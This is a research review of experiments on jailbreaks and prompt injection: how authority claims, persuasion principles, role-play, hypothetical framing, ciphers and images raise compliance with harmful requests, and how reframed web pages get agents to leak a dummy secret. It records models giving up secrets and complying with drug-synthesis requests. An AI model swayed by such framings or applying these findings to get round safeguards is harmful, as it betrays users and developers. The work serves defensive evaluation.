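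The team then put both requirements in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing. The sources were a chief executive and an intern in one version, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog in another, and a majority (such as 90% of surveyed experts) and a minority in a third. The table shows how often answers met the higher-ranked source's requirement, counting only answers that satisfied exactly one of the two.

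| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence these models more than system and user roles do, but the two are less comparable than they appear. In the social tests, they varied both the order of the requirements and which one had the higher-status source, so a cue with no influence would score about 50%. By that standard, Qwen-7B barely responded to the executive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern and the blog more than half the time. Only the majority clearly influenced all three models in the expected direction.

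In the role test, by contrast, the system's requirement always came first and the user's requirement always accompanied the task. A score of 14.4% could mean that the model favoured whichever requirement came later or was nearer the task. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models often followed the later of two messages. The low scores show that the system role failed to control these models, but not that a social cue would override it if the two were tested directly against each other.

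Appeals to consensus worked best here and almost worst in the prefix experiment. The wording could explain the difference. Being told that most experts endorse one requirement over another is a reason to prefer it, while the prefix experiment's claim that most AI assistants have managed a task implies only that the task is possible. The label "social proof" is therefore too broad to predict an effect.

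The weakness of the system role varies widely between models. The security company HiddenLayer tested how often 32 model configurations kept to the system message when a user asked them to break a rule (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026, *IH-Benchmark*). GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 93.1% of the time, but the figure was only 60.4% for Qwen3-235B, which is the same family and size as one of the most susceptible models in the prefix experiment. On rules about format and wording, the closest match to the earlier study, the three scored 97.9%, 91.7% and 62.0%. The wording of the system message still made a difference. When users directly asked Qwen3-235B to break a rule, its score rose from 33% to 71% if the system message included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

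Leading models have clearly improved at following developers' rules, although the two studies used different tests. Users in the benchmark generally asked models to break a rule without claiming any status, so its high scores do not show that models would refuse a user who claimed authority.

Differences in training are a likely reason for the variation. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to put developers' instructions above users'. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the two gpt-oss models followed an opening developer instruction over conflicting later lines 63% and 76% of the time, while no Qwen configuration did so more than 42% of the time. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user and those on which the system role has no effect. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the system role had more influence on larger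 models. If some models can learn the ranking this well, instruction tuning does not inevitably produce poor role-following.

A real system role can have less effect than a written label. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues compared a policy in the actual system message with the same labelled text in a user message. The policy won less often from the system message in all 26 model configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. However, the tool descriptions also sit in or beside the system message, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the policy's position relative to those descriptions.

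### Authority cues in newer models

Two experiments from 2026 test the effect of authority on more recent models, though neither uses the prefix design. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note saying that a verified source endorsed a particular wrong answer. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note changed 45% to 88% of the previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

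The size of the effect depended on how authoritative the wording was. In all five open-weight models, suggesting the wrong answer changed the fewest responses when the suggestion was hedged and the most when it was attributed to a verified source. Every version named the same wrong answer, so the mere presence of a note cannot explain the difference. Kumar and Chopra also had the user claim to be an expert who was fairly sure of the wrong answer. In most models, this claim had less influence than the verified source, so one type of claim cannot measure a model's overall susceptibility to authority.

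This experiment suggests that authority cues matter in models beyond the five in the prefix study, but it tests a different task. A source's endorsement is evidence about a fact, and a reader may reasonably defer to a reliable source, whereas an administrator's claim is a reason to prioritise an instruction. A model could therefore resist one kind of cue and accept the other.

*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) examined whether an authority cue has a fixed weight that adds to the weight of other cues. Lee had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, settle conflicts between two people. In one scenario, two injured people need the only sleeping bag after a disaster. Lee varied whether the prompt called them a surgeon and a nurse, and whether the one with the hand injury had a medical report, and ran each version 200 times.

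If the cues simply added up, the report would have the same effect with or without the job titles. Two of the five models Lee could analyse this way departed significantly from that pattern, in opposite directions. In another scenario, a student and a professor each claimed the other had struck first. A medical report led models to protect the student when the student held it, but that protection reversed or disappeared when the professor held it.

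Three of the five models showed no significant interaction in the sleeping-bag test, so additive weights may be adequate for some models. Still, the sleeping-bag result is a reason for caution about the stable ranking in the prefix experiment, because Geng and colleagues tested one strategy at a time and attackers often combine several. A developer cannot infer the combined effect of reciprocity and claimed status from the fact that each is effective alone.

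### Effects on ordinary tasks

Framing has much less effect when a user asks a single question with a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, on subjects including school mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and social judgement. In most cases, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed. Results varied more on social questions, where the user's feelings could plausibly bear on the answer. Stronger emotional language made little further difference, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

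Research on politeness has found similar results for many models, with some large exceptions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite and rude prompts on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Tone had significant effects in only a few humanities subjects, and those effects mostly vanished when the researchers pooled all subjects. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful overall benefit from threatening models or offering them tips.

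Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, found larger differences in two of four models. They asked 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and repeated the test ten times. Accuracy varied across tones by 12.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did worst with flattery, and by 11.1 points in GPT-5 nano, which did best with a neutral tone and worst with threats. It varied by only 2.1 points in GPT-4o and 1.3 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best with threats. No tone helped or harmed all four models, in contrast to the shared ranking of strategies for conflicting instructions.

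One possible reason for the difference is that a frame cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks. When two instructions conflict, the model can usually carry out either, so a small change in priority is enough to alter the outcome. Framing can also change individual answers while leaving a model's average score almost the same, because the changes cancel out. Meincke and colleagues saw large swings on individual questions but could not predict which prompts would help. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and it improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did.

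### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. Common scoring methods look for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. Both can mark a model wrong when it gives the right answer in another form.

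Hua and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of models also became much more stable. The two scoring methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where conventional scoring already accounted for equivalent expressions.

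This objection is weak against the prefix experiment. Geng and colleagues used a judge that read the whole answer, and its classifications matched their own in all 200 answers they checked. If those answers were representative, the judge's error rate is probably below 1.5%, far too low to produce gains of 12 to 28 points. Hua and colleagues also studied paraphrases and changes of format, which provide no social reason to prefer one instruction. Their results make it less likely that the prefixes work only because models are generally sensitive to rewording.

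The tone experiments are more vulnerable to scoring errors. Dobariya and Kumar told models to reply with a single letter and used a program to extract it. If a threat made a model apologise or explain itself, the program could have missed a correct answer, which might account for part of GPT-5 nano's 11-point drop. Rescoring the full replies with a judge would show whether it does.

Better scoring does not remove all sensitivity to the prompt. When people marked a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues, the verdict on 27% of questions varied between right and wrong across the 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it varied on nearly half.

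## Experiments that compare attack families on requests models should refuse

To learn whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, researchers have to compare attack families on requests that models should refuse, not just on harmless instructions. They write a version of each harmful request for every family, send the plain requests as well, and score all the answers by the same rule. The main measure is each family's lift, which is its attack success rate minus the rate for the plain requests.

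The plain requests matter because some models comply without any attack. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade users on subjects from the trivial to the clearly harmful. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. If a role-play attack succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro with requests like these, that would not be evidence that the role-play had any effect, because the model would probably have complied without it.

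### Seven models and five families

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50 prompts from each of five families:

- direct requests, with no framing;
- role-play, which assigns the model an unrestricted persona;
- hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction, education or speculation;
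- instruction override, which imitates system-level commands;
- obfuscation, which disguises the wording with ciphers, altered spelling or another language.

Each model answered each prompt once. A judge model then labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table shows the percentage of answers labelled harmful or partly harmful.

| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation |
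|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 |
| All models | 7.7 | 14.0 | 53.4 | 8.0 | 62.3 |

The models' ranking varies by attack family. Mistral-7B has the highest attack success rate in all five families, but it also answered nearly half of the direct requests, so it had little refusal behaviour to break. Among the other six models, success rates ranged from 18% to 82% under hypothetical framing but only from 56% to 64% under obfuscation. With 50 prompts, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the obfuscation results cannot distinguish those six models. Llama-3-8B resisted hypothetical framing best but had the second-highest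 rate under obfuscation. The rank correlation between the two families across all seven models is only about 0.1.

The framing families also differ from one another. Without Mistral-7B, the average rate was 1% for direct requests, 3% for override, 6% for role-play and 47% for hypothetical framing, so override and role-play did little better than asking plainly. If these figures are right, hypothetical framing is closer in strength to obfuscation than to override or role-play, and a model's susceptibility to "framing" depends heavily on which frame the researcher picks.

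There are good reasons to doubt the figures. Niloy and Rahaman describe each family as 50 prompts that cover similar kinds of harm, rather than the same 50 requests reworded five ways, so the hypothetical prompts may have asked for milder things. Their judge also applied a loose standard for harm. It labelled 29% of all answers harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% fully harmful (7.1% for obfuscation). The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each answer. A non-expert who checked some of its labels found a much lower rate of harm.

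Niloy and Rahaman also scored the answers with a simple program that looked for refusal phrases. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models, at 40.8%, but by the judge model's scores it was the second least vulnerable, at 18.4%. Of the 102 answers from Llama that the program counted as successful attacks, at least 49 were refusals it missed because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

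### Matched requests on newer models

A comparison by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, comes closer to the ideal design. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests covering 11 kinds of harm, sent both plainly and rewritten by 11 attacks. Three of the models were small, and the other five included recent large ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. An answer counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave information that would materially help someone commit it.

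The unsafe rate rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. It reached 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Encoding, direct override and small changes to the wording produced rates of only 12.0% to 14.9%. Maple and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often when they frame the request as legitimate or put it in a structured format than when they change its surface form.

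Niloy and Rahaman found nearly the reverse. In their data, role-play added 6 points to the rate for plain requests and obfuscation added 55, whereas here role-play added about 25 and encoding at most 4. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference. Maple and colleagues tried several configurations of each attack on development requests and kept the most successful, while Niloy and Rahaman's role-play prompts relied on personas that developers have had years to train against. The scoring rules also differ. Niloy and Rahaman counted vague or incomplete answers as partly harmful, which makes obfuscation look more effective. Under the MLCommons rule, an answer that endorses a crime counts even if it contains no useful detail, which makes role-play look more effective because a villainous persona may well endorse a crime.

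Three of the large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. The rate of unsafe answers rose by only 3.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and by about 21 points on average for the three small models. Maple and colleagues offer possible reasons for the decreases. The models may have failed to understand the disguised request, the judge may have failed to decode the answer, or the models may have recognised the attack and refused it whatever it asked for. Sending harmless requests in the same attack formats would help to distinguish these explanations. The results are also averages over 11 attacks, so an individual attack may still work on a model whose average fell.

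Plain requests about violent crime produced unsafe answers only 1.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, those rates were 16.7% and 17.7%, and the rates for all 11 kinds of harm fell between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple and colleagues interpret this to mean that the attacks stop models from recognising the request, and so increase unsafe answers most for the harms that models otherwise refuse most reliably.

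The judge's errors could produce a similar pattern. Compared with human labels on a calibration set, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because every attack category would then have scored at least 37.9%, and none did. But if the judge wrongly flagged even one in eight safe answers to disguised prompts, every kind of harm would appear to rise towards the same level. MLCommons also excluded its "content framing and deception" category because the judge could not score it properly. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about role-play but provides little evidence about claimed authority or urgency.

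### Persuasion experiments

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with each one. In their first experiment, GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form. When the requests were rewritten, logical appeals and endorsements by an authority succeeded more than 60% of the time for some kinds of request, while threats did poorly. No technique worked best for every kind of request. Logical appeals were more effective for unauthorised legal advice than for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals were more effective for political campaigning.

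"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" is best known for reporting that persuasion succeeded on over 92% of 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An attack counted as a success if any one of up to 400 prompts worked (40 techniques, tried in ten rounds). If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.6% per prompt would produce that result. The paper's comparison with other attacks used fewer rounds and is more informative. On GPT-3.5, persuasion and automatically generated gibberish strings each succeeded on 86% of the requests. On GPT-4, persuasion succeeded on 88% and the strings on none. On two Claude models, persuasion never succeeded, and the other attacks succeeded on at most 4%. The ranking of attack families therefore depended on the model.

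Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about the prompts before publication and warned that the prompts "may not be effective anymore". The prompts soon stopped working on updated models, as Geng and colleagues noted. Training against the published examples cannot be the whole reason. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that a few-shot approach of this kind did not work on any of five target models, including the original Mistral-7B-Instruct, which came out in 2023, before Zeng and colleagues published.

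A group centred on the Wharton School has since run larger experiments with closer controls. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of influence in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who identified the principles, is a co-author. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length and tone that did not. The model complied 33% of the time with the controls and 72% of the time with the persuasive versions. According to Security Boulevard's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% when users asked for an insult, and from 38.5% to 76.5% when they asked how to make a restricted drug.

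In 2026, Meincke and colleagues repeated the work on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The requests concerned the synthesis of six regulated substances. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the percentages for each principle, and its 2025 figures cover only the insult request.

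| Principle | 2025 control | 2025 persuasive | 2026 control | 2026 persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32 | 72 | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 19 | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| Liking (praise) | 28 | 50 | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 12 | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13 | 85 | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90 | 96 | 57 | 76 |
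| Unity (shared identity, such as family) | 2 | 47 | 23 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle in the 2026 study, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that framing weakens refusals in models from different developers. The size of the effect varies more. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models differ in which principles affect them most. The order of the principles also depends on the task, since reciprocity was among the most effective with harmless instructions but produced one of the smallest increases here. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the results depend heavily on how they worded each one.

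In 2026, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and the six substances were the same throughout. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of the persuasion principles. The controls differed in their setting. Some, for example, placed the request in a short scene with a student, while the scarcity control presented it as a data message to a piece of software. These supposedly neutral settings were themselves powerful frames, but the experiment was not designed to measure their effect.

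Commitment produced the largest gain in 2026, but it changes more than the framing. The model first answers a related, easier question, so the conversation already contains its own answer about chemistry when it receives the second request. Excluding commitment lowers the average gain from 16 points to about 12.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to stronger models and harder requests. The 2025 breakdown casts some doubt on the role of harder requests, because compliance with the drug request in that study rose by 38 points, almost as much as for the insult. This comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different substances. In some conversations, the newer models' reasoning included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, which suggests that they were better at detecting persuasion than the older models.

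In July 2026, Lennart Meincke told Penn Today, "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques." The experiment supports this for borderline requests. The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The 16-point gain may not hold for requests that a model always refuses when asked plainly.

### The same request in a different structure

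Persuasion always adds something to the request, even if only a reason, whereas Broomfield and colleagues tried to vary only how the request was presented. They gave models the same harmful instructions as English text, as a translation, as a picture of the words and as several pictures that each held part of the sentence. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for models released in 2024.

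| Model | English text | Welsh text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 72 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 0 | 23 | 26 |

Presenting a request as a picture of a sentence raised the attack success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash from 3% to 72%. The picture added no claim of authority and no story, so refusals can fail without any framing. The weakness is broad enough to include at least the change from text to images.

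It does not follow that the same fault explains framing, because the pattern across models is irregular, while the persuasion results point in a consistent direction. Both Gemini models resisted translation completely but failed on pictures, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Changing an attack's structure sometimes made a model safer. When Broomfield and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a single message and 4% when spread over several turns. Gaps in refusal training that differ by developer would explain this irregular pattern better than a single trait would.

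Low attack success rates in this experiment can reflect a model's failure to understand the request or its refusal of the format, rather than safety. Models understood about 45% of the instructions written as Welsh or Tamil text, but only 3% of those shown as pictures of text in these languages. Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in the picture formats, so it was partly refusing the format. High rates also need careful interpretation, because an attack counted as successful if the answer engaged with the harmful request to any degree in any of three runs.

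### What can distort a comparison

Published attack sets often don't vary the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a released set in which all the prompts for one attack contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string at the end. A success rate from such a set shows only how well the attack works on that one request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and added a version of each without the string. Comparisons between attack families need both changes, because otherwise an attack can look strong only because models readily comply with the request it was tested on.

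Unequal effort causes a similar problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a genetic search, which breeds new prompts from successful ones, with attacks written by a language model. Against a target model whose system prompt primed it to refuse, the genetic search succeeded in 225 of 300 trials and the model-written attacks in 22. But the genetic search tested a median of 720 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour, compared with only 24 for the model-written attacks.

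This study is also useful because it reports which trials each method succeeded in. If two families exploit the same weakness, they should tend to succeed on the same requests. The genetic search succeeded in 20 of the 22 trials where the language model did. The overall correlation between the two methods was low, but this is weak evidence for separate weaknesses. When one method succeeds ten times as often as another, the correlation will be low even if the first succeeds in nearly every trial where the second does.

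Scoring affects the results of every study in this section. *JailMeter* (2026) lists papers that define success by how toxic the answer is, by how harmful it is or only by whether it responds to the prompt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used evaluators with human labels, points out that one may accept an answer that another rejects. A bias that is the same for every attack family would do little to distort a comparison, but if a judge errs more often on stories or ciphers than on plain text, its errors will look like differences between attacks.

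The people who commission attacks also introduce a framing effect, through the written instructions they give to red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. Feffer and colleagues tested how much those instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A language model followed each version to write and refine 100 attacks on each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

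Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions behind them included examples of harmful behaviour, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium ones. Naming a specific harm raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for physical harm and threats to autonomy. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

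The study manipulated only the kind of harm and the level of detail, and varying these changes both what the attacker asks for and how it asks. Examples and definitions came with the original five templates, so other features of those templates may account for their apparent effects. Feffer and colleagues did find the same patterns with a leading proprietary model as attacker and as target. If researchers write role-play prompts from instructions with examples and override prompts from instructions without them, they could create a difference of several points between the families. By comparison, the average effect of all the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark was only 7.6 points.

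The use of old models also distorts the picture. Niloy and Rahaman ran their tests in November 2026, but on small models from earlier generations, and most of the models Zeng and colleagues targeted date from 2023. The MLCommons results suggest that large recent models can behave quite differently, and can even show a negative average lift. A weakness found in every 2023 model may therefore have come from the training methods of that year rather than from something general to instruction-following models.

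### Leaving one family out of training

All these experiments compare models that have already been trained. They can show that several attack families succeed, but not whether they succeed for the same reason. A better test would change what a model has learned about some families and then measure whether another family succeeds more or less often.

Researchers would take an open model whose refusal data they control and train it to refuse harmful requests in every attack family except one. They would then measure the attack success rate for the omitted family, using new requests. Repeating this with each family left out in turn would show how far protection extends to families the model wasn't trained to refuse.

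The result fits in one number. For a given family, let *a* be the success rate before the extra training, *b* the rate after training on all the other families, and *c* the rate after training on every family, including this one. The share of the protection that transfers is

T = (a − b)/(a − c).

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 60% of the time at first and 10% after the model has trained on all the attack families, including role-play. If training on only the other families lowers the rate to 20%, T is 0.8, and most of the protection did not require role-play examples. If the rate falls only to 55%, T is 0.1, and the model has to learn to resist role-play separately.

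The theories make different predictions about T. If framing is a single weakness, training on claimed authority, urgency and hypotheticals should protect the model against role-play but do little against ciphers. If refusals fail wherever training examples are missing, T should be low for every family. A high T for both role-play and ciphers would suggest a weakness broader than framing.

A high T could also mean that the model has learned to refuse anything unusual, so the test needs harmless requests in every format, including that of the left-out family. It also needs a comparison model given the same amount of extra refusal training, but only on plain requests. Without that model, a general rise in caution would look like transfer between families.

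*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this protocol to a detector of attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, not to a model's own refusals. Trained on three of four attack families at a time, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising that goal and ignoring the presentation. A test of refusals would need many different harmful goals in each family, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

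*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training on each attack improves a model's safety, and finds that an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value as training data. Researchers should therefore choose training families that work in different ways, rather than those that succeed most often. They also have to keep the left-out family out of the training set. Attacks that a language model refines automatically often end up using role-play, so if role-play is the left-out family, the training set could still contain it under another name, which would make T too high.

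## Experiments with agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that sends data to a web address. It often has to read web pages and messages from strangers, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection.

In these experiments the user asks for something harmless, and researchers test whether the agent keeps to that task when the text it reads contains instructions to do something else. In one common design, researchers give the agent a dummy secret, a page that an outsider controls, and a tool for sending data. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the secret to the wrong address. A simple program can check this, which avoids most of the scoring problems in jailbreak research.

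### A leak presented as a routine step

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) used this design to measure how much the presentation of an injected instruction matters. Their agent receives the text of a web page, a request to summarise it, a dummy secret and a written policy. The policy forbids revealing the secret to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The agent then makes a single decision, either to reply or to send data to an address it names. The sending tool only records the attempt, so nothing leaves the machine.

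Every trial pairs a clean page with an altered one. An attack counts as a success only if the agent keeps the secret after reading the clean page and leaks it after reading the altered page.

Rahman and Kim first wrote ten openly worded pages, each using a different known type of injection, such as a direct command, hidden text, encoded text or an urgent request from an official. They ran each page 20 times. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the secret in 19.5% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 10.0% and GPT-4o in none.

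They then wrote eight pages designed to cause the same leak. One was a plain baseline, five presented the secret as a technical value that a routine message had to include, and two made the attacker's address look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40.0% of these trials. Its rate was 0% on three pages, including the baseline, and 100% on two others.

The two pages with a disguised address succeeded 40% and 70% of the time on GPT-4o, but they are a weaker test of framing. The policy allowed the agent to send the secret to the trusted address, so an agent that mistook the disguised address for the trusted one could leak the secret while following the policy, which is more like falling for a phishing link. The five pages that presented the secret as a technical value are a more direct test of framing, and they succeeded 0%, 0%, 10%, 100% and 100% of the time on GPT-4o.

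Rahman and Kim tested more models on both sets of pages. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model leaked the secret.

| Model | Openly worded pages | Reframed pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 27.5 |

Five of the six models show a large gap, but Mistral 7B shows almost none. Rahman and Kim treat Mistral's result as an anomaly, though they suggest that the model had little resistance for reframing to overcome. Gemma 2 does not fit this explanation well, because it leaked nearly as often as Mistral on the openly worded pages and had the largest gap of all. Across the six models, the leak rate on openly worded pages does not predict the size of the gap.

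All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and the other four have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The frame most like ordinary persuasion, a page that combined an official audit with urgency, never got GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 8B to leak the secret. That result comes from only one wording, and wording mattered a great deal even without reframing. GPT-4o mini leaked the secret in every trial with the openly worded page that steered its choice of tool, but in no trial with the plain baseline, which belongs to the same class of attack.

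### How many wordings an attacker needs

Each of these rates comes from a single page, so it may reflect the exact wording as much as the type of frame. To separate the two, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two most successful pages and ran every paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. Success rates for the first page's paraphrases ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points.

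An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. Rahman and Kim calculated the chance that at least one works when the attacker picks at random from the five wordings. The chance is 52% for one wording, 82% for two and 96% for three.

These figures all match a set of five paraphrases with success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0%. Of the ten possible pairs, seven include a paraphrase that always works. Two pairs combine the 60% paraphrase with one that never works, so they fail 40% of the time. The last pair consists of the two that never work, so it always fails. The average chance of failure is (2 × 0.4 + 1)/10, or 18%, which leaves an 82% chance of success. Of the ten possible sets of three, only one lacks a paraphrase that always works. It fails 40% of the time, so the average chance of failure is 4%.

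If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 77% of the time (1 − 0.48²), and at least one of three would succeed 89% of the time. The published figures are higher because the attacker never picks the same paraphrase twice. After the attacker tries a paraphrase that never works, the other four succeed 65% of the time on average.

An attacker who writes new pages does not draw from a fixed set of five, so this advantage largely disappears. If all possible paraphrases had the same mix of success rates as these five, 89% would be the better estimate for three attempts. But five paraphrases are too few to estimate that mix well. Three of the five worked at least some of the time, so the true share of paraphrases that ever work could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. If it were 23%, three attempts would include at least one such paraphrase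 only 54% of the time.

The result for the second page is much less alarming. Its paraphrases had a mean success rate of 14% and a standard deviation of 28 points, which is consistent with one paraphrase succeeding 70% of the time and four never succeeding. Assuming that split, the same calculation gives 14%, 28% and 42% for one, two and three attempts. The original page had succeeded in all 20 trials on GPT-4o. The 96% therefore describes the page whose paraphrases worked better, and Rahman and Kim chose both pages because they had already worked.

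Results also vary between repeated runs. The same test of the reframed pages on GPT-4o produced 64 leaks in 160 trials in one run and 51 in another, a difference of 8 percentage points. None of this undermines the narrower finding that some wordings reliably get the secret from a model that never leaked it on any of the ten openly worded pages.

### Framings that failed

Rahman and Kim also tried to predict which new pages would work. They wrote 13 new framings that presented the secret as a credential, an arbitrary identifier or another technical key. They expected a page to succeed when the secret was a natural value for the field the page described. All 13 failed on GPT-4o, with no leaks in 130 trials. In 60 further trials of these pages, the agent never tried to send anything, which it would have to do to leak the secret.

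A follow-up test reused a page that had worked, changing only its name for the secret and a short justification. With the original name, the agent leaked the secret in all ten trials. With names for arbitrary identifiers, it leaked it in 10 of 40 trials, although similar names had produced no leaks on the fresh pages. With names that marked the secret as a credential, it leaked nothing in 20 trials. The name evidently matters, but so does something else on the page that Rahman and Kim have not identified.

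The pages that worked also differed between models. One reframed page succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini, while another succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o mini and never on GPT-4o. If models followed any instruction that looked routine, more of the fresh pages should have worked, and the same pages should have worked on both models. The results are about equally consistent with a broad weakness whose triggers are specific to each model and with a collection of separate faults.

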